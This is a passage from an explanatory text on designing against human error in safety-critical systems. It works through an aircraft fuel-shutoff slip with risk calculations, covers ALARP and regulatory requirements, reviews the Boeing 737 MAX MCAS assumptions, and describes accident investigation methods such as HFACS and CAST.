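Hussey and Atchison draw on the psychologist Donald Norman for ways to reduce errors at source. People sometimes do the right thing to the wrong object, such as pouring coffee into a glass beside the cup, most often when the two objects are close together. They also start an unfamiliar sequence and slip into a familiar one that begins the same way. Hussey and Atchison therefore advise designers not to start a routine sequence and a safety-critical one with the same movements. In the OA-1K, opening the fuselage tank valve and shutting off the engine's fuel both begin with a reach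 to the same small area of the cockpit.

Physical devices do little about communication errors. *Predicting and mitigating crew error on the flight deck*, which analysed an engine bird strike and found over 200 possible failures, reports that the most common ones concerned communication. An interlock cannot detect that a pilot has misheard an altitude. Having the pilot read the altitude back can reveal the error, which is why the altitude task described earlier includes a readback.

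Undoing an error can take much more work than making it. In *Fine Grain Modeling of Task Deviations*, Martinie and Palanque studied controllers of the French satellite Picard who have to switch to a backup motor for its solar panels. The motor turns the panels, the system asks whether to stop, and the controller compares the current position with the target and presses "yes" or "no". A controller who presses the wrong button must carry out at least nine more activities, including realising that the panels are still turning and waiting for the right position to come round again, while keeping both positions in mind. The satellite may be short of power at the time, and Martinie and Palanque warn that the error could end the mission. Because this design would already meet a requirement that the controller can correct the error, a useful requirement would set a maximum time or number of steps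 for the correction.

A team needs a way to decide which errors deserve this attention. In *Accounting for Organisational faults in Task Model Based Systematic Analysis*, Fayollas, Martinie and colleagues extended a standard engineering table for equipment failures to cover human errors, their effects and how critical each one is. In the same satellite control room, some procedures have names that differ by only a few characters, so a controller can launch the wrong one. Fayollas and colleagues rate this error as critical because it could delay the mission. In their process, analysts then compare the costs and benefits of a redesign, change the system or the task, and repeat the analysis on the new version.

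Each requirement must also apply to a particular part of the system, and Hussey and Atchison distinguish the operator, the interface and the machine. A cover over a handle is a requirement on the interface, and a rule that a colleague must check is a requirement on operators. If a safety argument assumes that operators will have certain training or working conditions, they ask for evidence that these will last for the system's whole life. An engineer can still inspect a cover in twenty years' time, but it is harder to show that a squadron will still be checking as carefully.

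### How much protection is enough

The expected harm from one kind of error on each flight is:

harm per flight = n × p × (1 − r) × k

Here n is the number of opportunities for the error on a flight, p is the probability of the error at each opportunity, r is the share of errors stopped before they take effect, and k is the probability that an error causes harm if it isn't stopped. The team has to define harm, which in this example is the loss of the aircraft.

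For the valve check, n is 1, because crews do the check on nearly every flight. Let p be 0.003, the unadjusted THERP estimate, and let k be 0.1, as in the earlier cost calculation. If the team sets a target of one aircraft in a million flights, it can rearrange the formula to find the smallest acceptable r:

r ≥ 1 − target / (n × p × k) = 1 − 0.000001 / 0.0003 = 0.9967

The safeguards may miss at most one error in 300. Without them, the fleet would lose an aircraft about once in 3,300 flights, 300 times the target rate. The values of p and k are illustrative, but the calculation shows roughly how reliable the safeguards must be.

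The cheapest safeguard would be a second person who checks. Suppose the checker would make such an error with a probability of 0.003 when working alone, and is moderately dependent on the pilot. The THERP formula gives a probability of (1 + 6 × 0.003)/7, or about 0.145, that the checker misses the pilot's error. So r is about 0.855, and the fleet loses an aircraft about once in 23,000 flights, which is some 44 times the acceptable rate.

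A more careful checker would hardly help, because at this level of dependence even a perfect checker misses one error in seven, which leaves the risk 43 times too high. A 0.855 probability of catching the error is optimistic for the OA-1K's instructor, who may notice it too late.

The team can also lower the other factors. If the crew did the check while taxiing, a stopped engine would rarely lead to the loss of an aircraft. If k were 0.0001, the harm would be 1 × 0.003 × 0.0001, or three aircraft lost in ten million flights, and the design would meet the target without a safeguard. An engineer would first have to confirm that a check on the ground finds the same faults and that the valve is unlikely to stick after take-off.

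Some mistakes in using the formula make a design look safer than it is. A team might count an automatic engine restart as a safeguard in r and then lower k because the engine usually restarts, which counts the same device twice. It might also miss an opportunity for error, such as the pilot reaching for the silver lever again to close the valve. If that reach were as risky as the first, n would be 2 and r would have to be at least 0.9983.

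The team also has to show that the design achieves the r it needs. To be 95% confident that a safeguard misses fewer than one error in 300, the team needs about 900 trials without a miss. A test rig can turn a handle 900 times in an afternoon. Nobody can stage 900 realistic errors in front of the same instructor, because the instructor will start to expect them after the first few. This is a practical reason to put a demanding requirement on equipment rather than on a person. Rig tests show only that the equipment works when new, so maintenance and inspection have to keep it working.

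### Requirements for the valve check

The red handle turns clockwise, according to Task & Purpose, and the silver lever pulls back, so requiring different movements would have changed nothing. According to AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, the shutoff isolated the fuel supply from the firewall, the partition between the engine and the rest of the aircraft, so selecting another tank cannot help once the valve has closed.

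An interlock that keeps the shutoff open while the engine is running normally would have prevented the accident. But a pilot may see smoke before any sensor detects a fire, and pilots commonly shut off the fuel before a forced landing to reduce the risk of fire. Suppose that pilots need to shut off a running engine on one flight in 100,000, that the interlock blocks them every time, and that half of those flights end in the loss of the aircraft. The interlock would then cause 0.00001 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.000005 losses per flight, five times the target for the error it was meant to prevent. An override that works 99 times in 100 would reduce this to a twentieth of the target, but it would also make the interlock work much like a guard.

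The table gives five requirements that leave the shutoff available. The times in it are examples, and an engineer would have to set the actual times from the engine's behaviour.

| Requirement | What it does | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot can see the silver lever from the normal seating position, wherever the power lever is | Makes the error less likely | Seat the shortest and tallest pilots and move the power lever through its range | A change to the layout, which pilots then have to relearn |
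| The red handle cannot turn until the pilot lifts a cover, and a gloved pilot can do both within two seconds | Makes the error harder | Time pilots in daylight, darkness and smoke | Up to two seconds in a real fire |
| A voice warning names the fuel shutoff to both crew members within half a second of the handle moving | Reveals the error | Turn the handle while the radio and intercom are busy | One more voice in a real emergency |
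| Fuel keeps flowing for ten seconds after the handle turns, unless the fire detector has tripped or the pilot uses a separate "immediate" control | Limits the effect | Turn the handle on a fuel system rig | Ten more seconds of fuel for a fire that the detector misses, and a timer that can fail |
| If fuel stops for up to five seconds and then returns, the engine recovers its power without any action by the crew | Leaves time to undo the error | Interrupt the fuel on an engine test stand | A new ignition or control function to certify |

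The last requirement comes from the accident, in which restoring the fuel did not restart the engine. The team could use this requirement instead of the ten-second delay if engineers found the delay too dangerous in a fire.

Suppose the team fits the cover, the warning and the ten-second delay. Suppose also, for illustration, that the cover stops 90% of the errors and the pilot turns the handle back in time in 97% of the rest. If these safeguards are independent, 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003 of the errors get through. The harm per flight is then 0.003 × 0.003 × 0.1, or about nine in ten million, just within the target.

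That margin disappears if the safeguards are dependent. A pilot who has deliberately lifted the cover is convinced the handle is the right one, and may take longer to believe the warning. If one in ten such pilots fails to turn the handle back, the probability of harm rises to three in a million.

Now let p be 0.03, the SPAR-H estimate with the hidden lever and low experience but without the stress of the accident flight. The Aviationist lists poor communication and weak crew co-ordination among the contributing factors, so a higher p is plausible on busy training flights.

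| | p = 0.003 | p = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest acceptable r | 0.9967 | 0.99967 |
| Errors the safeguards may miss | 1 in 300 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Harm with no safeguard, as a multiple of the target | 300 | 3,000 |
| Harm with a moderately dependent checker | 44 times the target | 436 times the target |
| Harm with the cover, warning and delay, if independent | 0.9 times the target | 9 times the target |
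| Trials without a miss needed to demonstrate r | about 900 | about 9,000 |

The cover, the warning and the delay no longer meet the target. The team could look for another safeguard, but making the silver lever visible may be easier. According to SPAR-H, a normal layout has a tenth of the error probability of a poor one, which would bring p back to 0.003 and the harm back within the target. The design would then depend on that factor of ten, which is one of the least certain judgements in the estimate. Estimates of error probability are often wrong by a factor of ten, so it would be prudent to write the requirements for p = 0.03 even if 0.003 is the best estimate.

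### Checking a design against generated errors

A person working through a task by hand will trace the effects of perhaps a few dozen errors, probably the ones that come to mind first. Researchers have tried to have software generate the errors and trace all their effects. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, says part of this work began with Fields, one of the York researchers. In 2001, Fields wrote patterns that could reproduce every form of error in a classification by Hollnagel, such as omission, repetition and intrusion (adding an unplanned action). But an analyst had to insert the patterns in the task by hand, so the method could not show the effect of an error that nobody had thought of.

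Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, automated that step. The analyst first writes the normal task as a hierarchy of activities and actions, with conditions for starting, repeating and finishing each activity. Software then adds possible errors to this model. At each action, the modelled person may leave it out, repeat an action, jump to another part of the task or do something unplanned. The analyst sets the maximum number of errors. Several errors in a row can make up a more complex one, such as reversing two steps by skipping an action and then going back to it.

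The analyst combines this task with models of the controls and displays, the machine and its surroundings, then states a safety property, a condition that must always hold. For the OA-1K it might be "the engine never loses its fuel during a valve check". The analyst then runs a model checker, as in the paint workshop example. If no reachable state of the combined model breaks the property, the checker has proved that the modelled design satisfies it despite that number of errors. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, a list of steps leading to the violation.

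A simpler approach is to let the modelled operator press anything at any time. Bolton and colleagues point out that this can produce sequences nobody would perform, and that it reveals little about systems in which the operator can always cause a failure. A pilot, for instance, can always crash the aircraft. Starting from the normal task and allowing a limited number of departures from it keeps the results closer to what people do.

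They demonstrated the method on a radiation therapy machine. Such a machine may offer a weak electron beam for shallow treatment and X-rays for deeper treatment. To produce X-rays, it uses a much stronger electron beam, which can kill a patient if the equipment that converts and spreads it is not in place. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a machine with both modes, gave six patients massive overdoses. In two of those accidents, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within seconds, but the software had not fully registered the correction. The model checker found a potential problem that followed from a generated human error. Bolton and colleagues changed the design, and the problem could no longer occur in the model. The York method also moves from error to effect to requirement, but in this study a program searched for the errors and checked the remedy.

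The drawback is the amount of computation required. If each step of a task allows 12 different errors, for example omitting the step, repeating it or using any of ten wrong controls, the number of ways to make a given number of errors at different steps grows as follows.

| Number of errors | Task with 4 steps | Task with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 240 |
| 2 | 864 | 27,360 |
| 3 | 6,912 | 1,969,920 |

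A model checker avoids some of this work by merging sequences that lead to the same state. But it must also combine the person's states with the machine's, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts that run at the same time. Models of whole aircraft or control rooms can exceed the computer's memory, so analysts check one task with a simplified model of the machine.

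The way the software generates errors affects how much computation the analysis needs and which problems it finds. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser, in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*, compare methods that alter individual actions with methods that model failures of attention, such as overlooking the condition for starting an activity. The computation needed to alter actions grows exponentially with the number of errors, while the computation needed to model failures of attention grows roughly in proportion to it. Researchers had applied one approach to a radiation therapy machine and the other to a pain medication pump, and neither could reproduce the failure that the other had found, so a design that passed one check could have failed the other.

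Their newer method classifies errors by where the person departs from the task, and it accounted for the errors found by both older approaches. Applied to the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter, it found known failures and some that nobody had identified before. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from three cases that the developers chose themselves.

A proof of this kind covers only what the analyst put in the model. If the model included only the silver lever, the tank valve and its indicator, the program would find no way to stop the engine. If it also included the red handle as something within reach, the program would find the accident at the first error. The analyst therefore still has to list the nearby controls, as in the search with guide words.

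The model of the machine can hide a problem just as easily. Suppose the analyst includes the red handle but assumes that the engine runs whenever the valve is open. A design in which the pilot turns the handle back after five seconds would then satisfy the property "the engine is running at the end of the check", even though the real engine did not restart. To catch this, someone who knows the engine has to add a state to the model for an engine that has run down.

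The method also assumes that people know the task, so it mainly covers slips and lapses, and it gives no probabilities. If the red handle had a cover, the accident would require two errors, lifting the cover and turning the handle, and the design would pass a check limited to one error. But the accident would still be more likely than two independent errors, because a pilot who has confused the handles may do both as a single intended action. A team can use the program to find sequences the team has missed, but it then needs the formula for harm per flight to decide which ones require a design change.

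## Managing the risk that remains

Even if all its safeguards worked independently, the design in the previous section would still lose about nine aircraft in ten million flights to the valve check. Every design leaves some risk. The organisation that runs the system has to decide what else to do about it, satisfy itself and usually a regulator that this is enough, and keep checking its assumptions about people.

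### The order of the measures

*Safety Critical Tasks and Management of Human Error* (Miguez, Roels and Cameron, 2019) describes how an offshore oil company reviewed more than 400 tasks. For tasks that needed more protection, the method is to look first for ways to remove the hazard, then to reduce what people have to do, then to improve the equipment, and only then to consider procedures and people's performance.

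Measures near the top come first because they work even when nobody is paying attention, while those near the bottom depend on the same attention that failed. A rule telling pilots to look before they pull a lever can fail through the slip it is meant to prevent. Procedures and training are still useful while an organisation waits for new equipment.

For the valve check, the measures might look like this. The owners are examples.

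| Measure | Strength or weakness | Owner | Evidence that it still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign: do the check on the ground | A stopped engine does little harm there, whatever the pilot does | Head of flight procedures | Comparison of the faults found on the ground and in the air |
| Barrier: a cover over the red handle | It needs nobody's attention, but a pilot who is sure of the handle will lift it | Cockpit engineer | Inspection at each service |
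| Alarm: a voice warning | A pilot has to hear it, believe it and act within seconds | Avionics engineer | Tests with the intercom busy |
| Procedure: the pilot names the lever and waits for the instructor to confirm | Busy crews may say the words out of habit | Chief instructor | Observation on ordinary flights |
| Training: practice in the Block 1 cockpit before the first flight | It fades, and does little against slips | Training unit | Simulator checks months later |

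Miguez and colleagues use a form with a row for each key step. It records the possible failure, the conditions that affect it, the existing controls, the consequence if nobody corrects it, and any further controls. They want each control to be specific to the error, so "competence" is not an acceptable entry. The form has no column for the owner of each control. A team should add one, because a broken cover or a lapsed briefing is likely to go unnoticed if no particular person is responsible for it.

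In practice, organisations often start at the bottom of the list. NOPSEMA's *Human error risk reduction to ALARP* (2025) criticises Australian offshore operators for relying mainly on training and other ways of preventing errors, with few measures to catch errors or limit their effects. The regulator's table of examples lists a checklist as a way to eliminate memory lapses, which overstates what a checklist can do, since people often tick several boxes at once.

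### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain and Australia, organisations are usually expected to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore energy regulator, explains this as showing, with reasoned and supported arguments, that no other practicable option could reasonably reduce the risk further. English courts have held since 1949 that an organisation may reject a measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

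Meeting a numerical target is therefore not enough. Suppose the OA-1K already has the cover, the warning and the ten-second delay, which together just meet the target. Rearranging the cockpit to make the silver lever visible would cost another $100,000 per aircraft. Over 2,000 flights, each aircraft has a 0.0018 chance of being lost through the valve check. If a loss costs $17.9 million for the aircraft and, for illustration, $10 million for each of two lives, the expected loss is 0.0018 × $37.9 million, or about $68,000. If the visible lever removes nine-tenths of the errors, it is worth about $61,000 per aircraft.

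An ordinary cost–benefit test would reject the change because it costs 1.6 times its benefit. Under ALARP, that ratio is hard to call grossly disproportionate, so the team would probably have to make the change. The answer also depends on the stage of the project, because moving a lever on a drawing costs far less than moving it in a finished aircraft.

NOPSEMA advises against applying cut-offs to error probabilities, such as forbidding a task if the probability exceeds some value. Estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten, so a task could pass or fail by chance. The regulator finds the analysis more useful for showing which conditions make the error likely.

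### Claiming credit for a person's action

A safety case is a written argument, usually for a regulator, that an organisation has its major risks under control. The organisation claims credit for human action whenever this argument depends on a person to prevent an accident or limit the harm.

NOPSEMA objects to safety cases that list human error as a hazard, like a gas leak, rather than as something that can defeat a control. Analysts who list it as a hazard tend to propose training as the answer, while those who ask how a particular control could fail have to look at what the person would need to do. If the control is "the operator closes the inlet when the high-level alarm sounds", the safety case should show that the operator will hear the alarm, understand it, reach the valve and close it before the tank overflows.

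The process industry limits how much risk reduction a company can claim for an operator's response to an alarm. In a layers of protection analysis, a team multiplies the frequency of an initial fault by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. Analysts commonly assume that the operator's response fails at least one time in ten. Under IEC 61511, the industry's international standard for safety systems, an alarm that runs on the plant's ordinary control system can count for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk.

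The credit is limited partly because it covers the whole chain from sensor to valve. If the alarm fails 3 times in 100, the operator 5 times and the valve once, the response fails about 9 times in 100. Alarms also seldom sound alone in a real emergency, and operators miss more of them when many sound together. Lower failure rates are also hard to prove. A company needs 29 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10, and 299 to be as confident that it is below one in 100.

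The safeguards also have to be independent. Suppose a tank's level control fails once in ten years, the operator's response to the alarm fails one time in ten, and an automatic trip fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 10,000 years. But if the control and the alarm share a level sensor, a stuck sensor can cause the overfilling and keep the alarm silent. The team then can't count the operator's response as a safeguard, and the estimate for such faults becomes once in 1,000 years. One in ten is also the most credit the operator's response can get, and it gets none if the operator needs five minutes and has only four.

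### What regulators require in 2026

The US rule on flight-crew error in large aircraft is section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2013) added it after a working group noted that design can contribute to crew error. The current text, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR), requires that controls suit the urgency of the task, that crews can see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it, and that the equipment behaves predictably. "To the extent practicable", the equipment must also help crews manage the errors that a designer can reasonably expect in service.

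The last requirement excludes errors of manual flying skill, malicious or reckless acts, and acts under threat of violence. The European rule has the same number, CS 25.1302, and EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* includes guidance on showing compliance with it and designing for error management.

The OA-1K is a military aircraft, so the rule for large civil aircraft does not apply to it, but it is a useful test case. The pilot noticed the error and reversed it within five seconds, but the engine still stopped. A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that this cockpit helped the crew manage the error.

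| | Large civil aircraft | US nuclear plants | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main texts | 14 CFR 25.1302 and CS 25.1302 | NUREG-0711, Revision 3, which guides the regulator's reviewers | EU Regulation 2017/745; in the US, 21 CFR Part 820 and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance on human factors |
| Errors covered | Those reasonably expected in service, with the exclusions above | Errors in the human actions that matter most to safety | Errors in using the device, especially those that could cause serious harm |
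| What the applicant does | Provides means to manage errors, as far as practicable | Designs the control room, procedures and training to support those actions | In the EU, makes the design safe, then adds protection, then gives information and training |
| Typical evidence | Analysis and tests with pilots | Trials of the complete control room with operating crews | Trials with representative users, at least 15 from each distinct group under the US guidance |

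The EU device rules are stricter than ALARP in that manufacturers must reduce risk "as far as possible" without worsening the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and cannot stop because of cost. The US quality rules for devices changed in February 2026, when Part 820 adopted the international standard ISO 13485, but manufacturers still have to validate that a device meets its users' needs. For nuclear plants, the American reviewers also expect a programme to monitor human performance after start-up, and the British regulator keeps the 30-minute principle described earlier for fast-acting faults.

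None of the three sets a numerical limit on credit for human action like the one in the process industry, so how far a manufacturer can rely on a person depends on the quality of its evidence. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX went wrong because that evidence was weak.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail. MCAS acted when a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gave a high reading. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

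Boeing rated a false activation as a "major" hazard, meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The two higher ratings, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", require more rigorous analysis. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), explains that Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. According to ThePrint, Boeing allowed one second for recognition and three more for the reaction.

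Boeing tested these assumptions in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor that could set off MCAS, so the pilots got none of the other warnings that such a sensor would cause.

Accounts differ on how much stabiliser movement the tests covered. The NTSB reports that Boeing said the pilots had assessed movement to MCAS's full limit. The Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had considered only three seconds of movement, or 0.81 degrees, and no repeated activations. At that rate, the nine-second activation on one of the accident flights would have moved the stabiliser about 2.4 degrees.

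On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation until the last few, which they did not fully correct. All 189 people on board died. The crew had not known that MCAS existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

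On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX faced the same combination of warnings. Unlike the Lion Air crew, they apparently used the switches that cut off electric trim, as Boeing had assumed pilots would. But the stabiliser was already out of position, and they had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level. According to the flight data, electric trim was working again about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

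A third crew had encountered the fault and survived, on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. According to ThePrint, they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, 55 times as long as the four seconds Boeing had allowed. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them.

The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. They also concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew were wrong and did not fit the "major" rating, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

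Under the process industry's limit, analysts would have had to assume that at least one crew in ten would fail to respond properly. If such a failure could destroy the aircraft, they could not have rated a false activation "major", and they would have had to reconsider a system that depended on one sensor.

Boeing changed the design of MCAS instead of relying only on better pilot training. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to false data, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot overcome it with the control column, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*.

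The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They included that manufacturers should reassess other airliners whose safety depends on similar assumptions, and that the FAA should develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). In December 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating its review of a system safety assessment to a manufacturer until the agency has reviewed and validated the human factors assumptions behind it. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for these assessments across an airliner's systems, including flight controls.

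The text of section 25.1302 has not changed since 2013. The reforms have mainly changed who checks assumptions about crews and how they do it. That is reasonable, because the rule already required systems that crews could understand and control, and the failure was in the evidence. In 2026 the FAA proposed a wider revision of the rules for large aircraft, and the Department of Transportation has since extended the comment period.

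### Testing assumptions with real crews

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show that a simulator trial should reproduce the cause of a failure, with every resulting alarm and false reading, and continue for as long as the failure would. The participants should be ordinary pilots or operators, including some with little experience, who do not know what is coming. The team should decide beforehand what counts as success.

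An average recovery time can hide the pilots who recover too late. Suppose 20 pilots in an OA-1K simulator turn the red handle by mistake because a researcher has swapped the labels. On average they turn it back in four seconds, within the ten-second delay, but two of them take 11 and 14 seconds. The previous section assumed that 3% of pilots would be too late, and here 10% were. Even if the true figure were 3%, two or more of 20 pilots would be late in about 12% of such tests. The result therefore does not disprove the assumption, but it is a good reason to test more pilots or lengthen the delay.

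US guidance on medical devices recommends testing at least 15 users from each user group. A trial with 15 users has only a 14% chance of revealing an error that one user in 100 makes, so organisations need to keep monitoring for errors after the system enters service.

### Monitoring in service

Accidents are too rare to show whether an assumption is right. With the cover, the warning and the delay, the expected loss in 5,000 valve checks is 0.0045 aircraft, so the absence of a crash is almost no evidence that the assumptions are correct. But if pilots reach for the red handle in 0.003 of checks, as assumed, there should be about 15 wrong reaches, and the cover should stop all but one or two. If instructors count 60, the assumed error probability is about four times too low, and the team can act before anyone is hurt.

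Somebody also has to pass on what crews see. After the Lion Air flight on which the crew stopped MCAS, the captain reported the disagreeing displays to an engineer. But the aircraft's log contained no record of the continuous stall warning or the use of the runaway stabiliser procedure, so the next crew did not know what had worked the day before. Indonesian investigators counted this omission among the contributing factors.

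The National Academies' *FAA Should Modernize its Safety Practices to Manage Emerging Hazards* (2024) warns that automation may make it harder for operators to notice and report safety concerns. Its committee wants the FAA to work out which data to collect as roles change. Collecting data doesn't reduce risk unless someone acts on it. In November 2026, the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* reported that the FAA and the US Army had not adequately identified and addressed long-standing weaknesses around Reagan National Airport before a midair collision there in January 2025. Some of the risks remained almost two years later.

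### Learning from work that goes well

Organisations usually monitor errors and near misses, which Hollnagel argues leaves out most of the evidence. If a task goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, an organisation that studies only failures ignores the other 9,999. He holds that people constantly adjust their work to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments usually work, but occasionally several combine to produce a bad outcome. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes his method for studying this, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which models the functions that everyday work needs and how variations in them can affect each other.

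Aviation has begun to take up the idea. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), a NASA report, notes that pilots and controllers make many correct judgements every day, but organisations rarely collect data on them. The 2026 report in the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* series, which Congress requested, treats the contribution of pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff as a measurable part of the safety system. It recommends better workforce data, changes to safety analysis, and stronger safety culture and oversight. The committee hopes operational data will reveal new hazards before they appear in the usual safety figures.

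The main objection is that success is hard to measure. Failures such as an overflowing tank are easy to count, but a flight without incident may reflect skill, good weather or luck. Researchers at NASA and Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, are trying to solve this by analysing recordings of simulator sessions, and pilots' commentaries on them, for signs that crews anticipated problems, planned for them and co-ordinated their response. Someone still has to decide what counts as anticipating a problem, and an observer who knows that the flight ended well may see good judgement where there was none. Researchers could test such a measure by checking whether different observers give the same ratings and whether highly rated crews cope better with unfamiliar failures.

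Some useful facts about successful work need no such rating. For example, the surviving Lion Air crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to succeed, and Boeing could have seen from that time that its four-second assumption was wrong. For the valve check, a team could watch experienced Block 1 pilots find the silver lever. If most of them lean to one side or feel along the power lever, they are making up for the layout, and a pilot with 3.2 hours in that cockpit may not yet have learned to do so.

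## Investigating an accident that involved human error

Accident investigators study a real event, with recordings, wreckage and witnesses, while analysts who predict errors have to imagine what might happen. But investigators know how the event ended, which makes it harder to judge what the people involved could have foreseen.

### Reconstructing the events

The investigator first builds a timeline, noting each entry's source and how exact it is. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), which sets rules for investigations meant to prevent further accidents, the sequence starts with the first action that mattered. This may be a design problem or a poor training programme from before the day of the accident. The sequence ends once all the damage has occurred.

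A timeline is more useful if it shows what each person knew at the time. The table does this for the OA-1K crash, using The Aviationist's sequence of events, which comes from the accident board's report. The pilots' beliefs are partly inferred, and an investigator would check them in interviews.

| Event | Student, front seat | Instructor, rear seat |
|---|---|---|
| The instructor calls for the valve check | Has trouble hearing over engine and wind noise | Does not know about the trouble |
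| The student turns the red handle | Thinks he has done the check, and turns to his intercom | Expects a brief test of the tank valve |
| Four to five seconds later, the student turns the handle back | Knows that he cut off the fuel | Does not know |
| The engine loses power and the instructor takes control | Knows the likely cause | Sees a loss of power with no obvious cause |
| The instructor overrides the fuel control unit, calls mayday and prepares to land | Has still not mentioned the handle | Still does not know |

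Next, the investigator describes the task as people actually do it. Air Force safety investigators must set out how the person should have done the task, how they did it, and why the two differed. The written checklist covers only the first. If other crews also reach for the silver lever without looking, the student was doing the check in the normal way, and a finding that he broke the procedure would miss the problem.

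The investigator then describes the error in neutral words. "The student turned the red handle clockwise instead of pulling the silver lever back" describes a slip, in which the student had the right plan but used the wrong control. "The student carelessly shut off the fuel" blames the student and gives a designer less information. The Air Force rules include a model finding in which a distracted pilot "failed to extend the landing gear". It states who did what and why, but it is of little use to a designer, who also needs to know what distracted the pilot and why no warning got through.

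Investigators next ask why the action made sense at the time. The student could hardly hear, the red handle was in plain view, and the power lever partly hid the silver one. He had done most of his OA-1K flying in a cockpit where he would presumably have found the correct lever by reaching to that corner. The instructor's response also made sense from the rear seat. The fuel control unit meters fuel to the engine, so someone who did not know about the handle could reasonably suspect a fault there.

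These answers lead to conditions that somebody else created, such as the size of the power lever, the order in which students fly the two versions, and the lack of any indication to the instructor that the valve was closed. The investigator has to test each proposed cause by asking whether the accident would still have happened without it. The Air Force rules add a check on the whole chain of findings. The investigator reads the last finding, asks "why?", and checks whether the finding before it gives the answer. If it does not, the chain has a gap.

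### Hindsight and error as a symptom

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was once they know it happened. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than people who had not been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They also gave more weight to the facts that pointed towards it.

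An investigator who knows that the red handle stopped the engine will notice it in every photograph of the cockpit, but to the student it was one of many controls, and he was concentrating on a call he could barely hear.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker regards "human error" as a judgement made after the outcome and as a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system. People generally do what seems reasonable given their goals, their knowledge and what they are attending to. Investigators who find that a pilot made an error should therefore go on to find out why the pilot acted that way.

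One objection is that this reasoning has no natural end. An investigator could trace the accident from the power lever to its designer, then to the designer's budget, and then to the government behind the budget. A practical rule is to stop at the last condition that someone has the power to change. Another objection is that some people do act recklessly, and an investigator determined to find a good reason for every action could excuse them. But an investigator can ask why an action made sense to the person who took it without approving of it.

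Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by showing the evidence, in order and only up to a certain moment, to pilots who do not know what happened next. They can also repeat the task in a simulator. Suppose 20 pilots who are new to the Block 1 cockpit do the valve check with a noisy intercom. Even at the highest earlier estimate of the error probability, 0.057, there is a 31% chance that none of them would turn the red handle, so a test without errors would not rule out the layout as a cause. Investigators would learn more by also recording when pilots hesitate or start to reach for the wrong control.

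### What HFACS and CAST make investigators look for

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the causes of an accident into four levels. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* lists these as unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Unsafe acts, the lowest level, are the active errors, and the other three levels cover the latent conditions. The levels contain 18 or 19 categories, depending on the version. The US Department of Defense has its own variant, which the Air Force's accident boards must use.

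CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. The investigator draws a diagram of the people and organisations that were supposed to keep the system safe, showing the instructions that pass down and the information that comes back. For each one, the investigator asks what they were responsible for, what they believed about the situation, and why their actions seemed right.

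| | HFACS | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The unsafe act | The loss, and the limits that should have prevented it |
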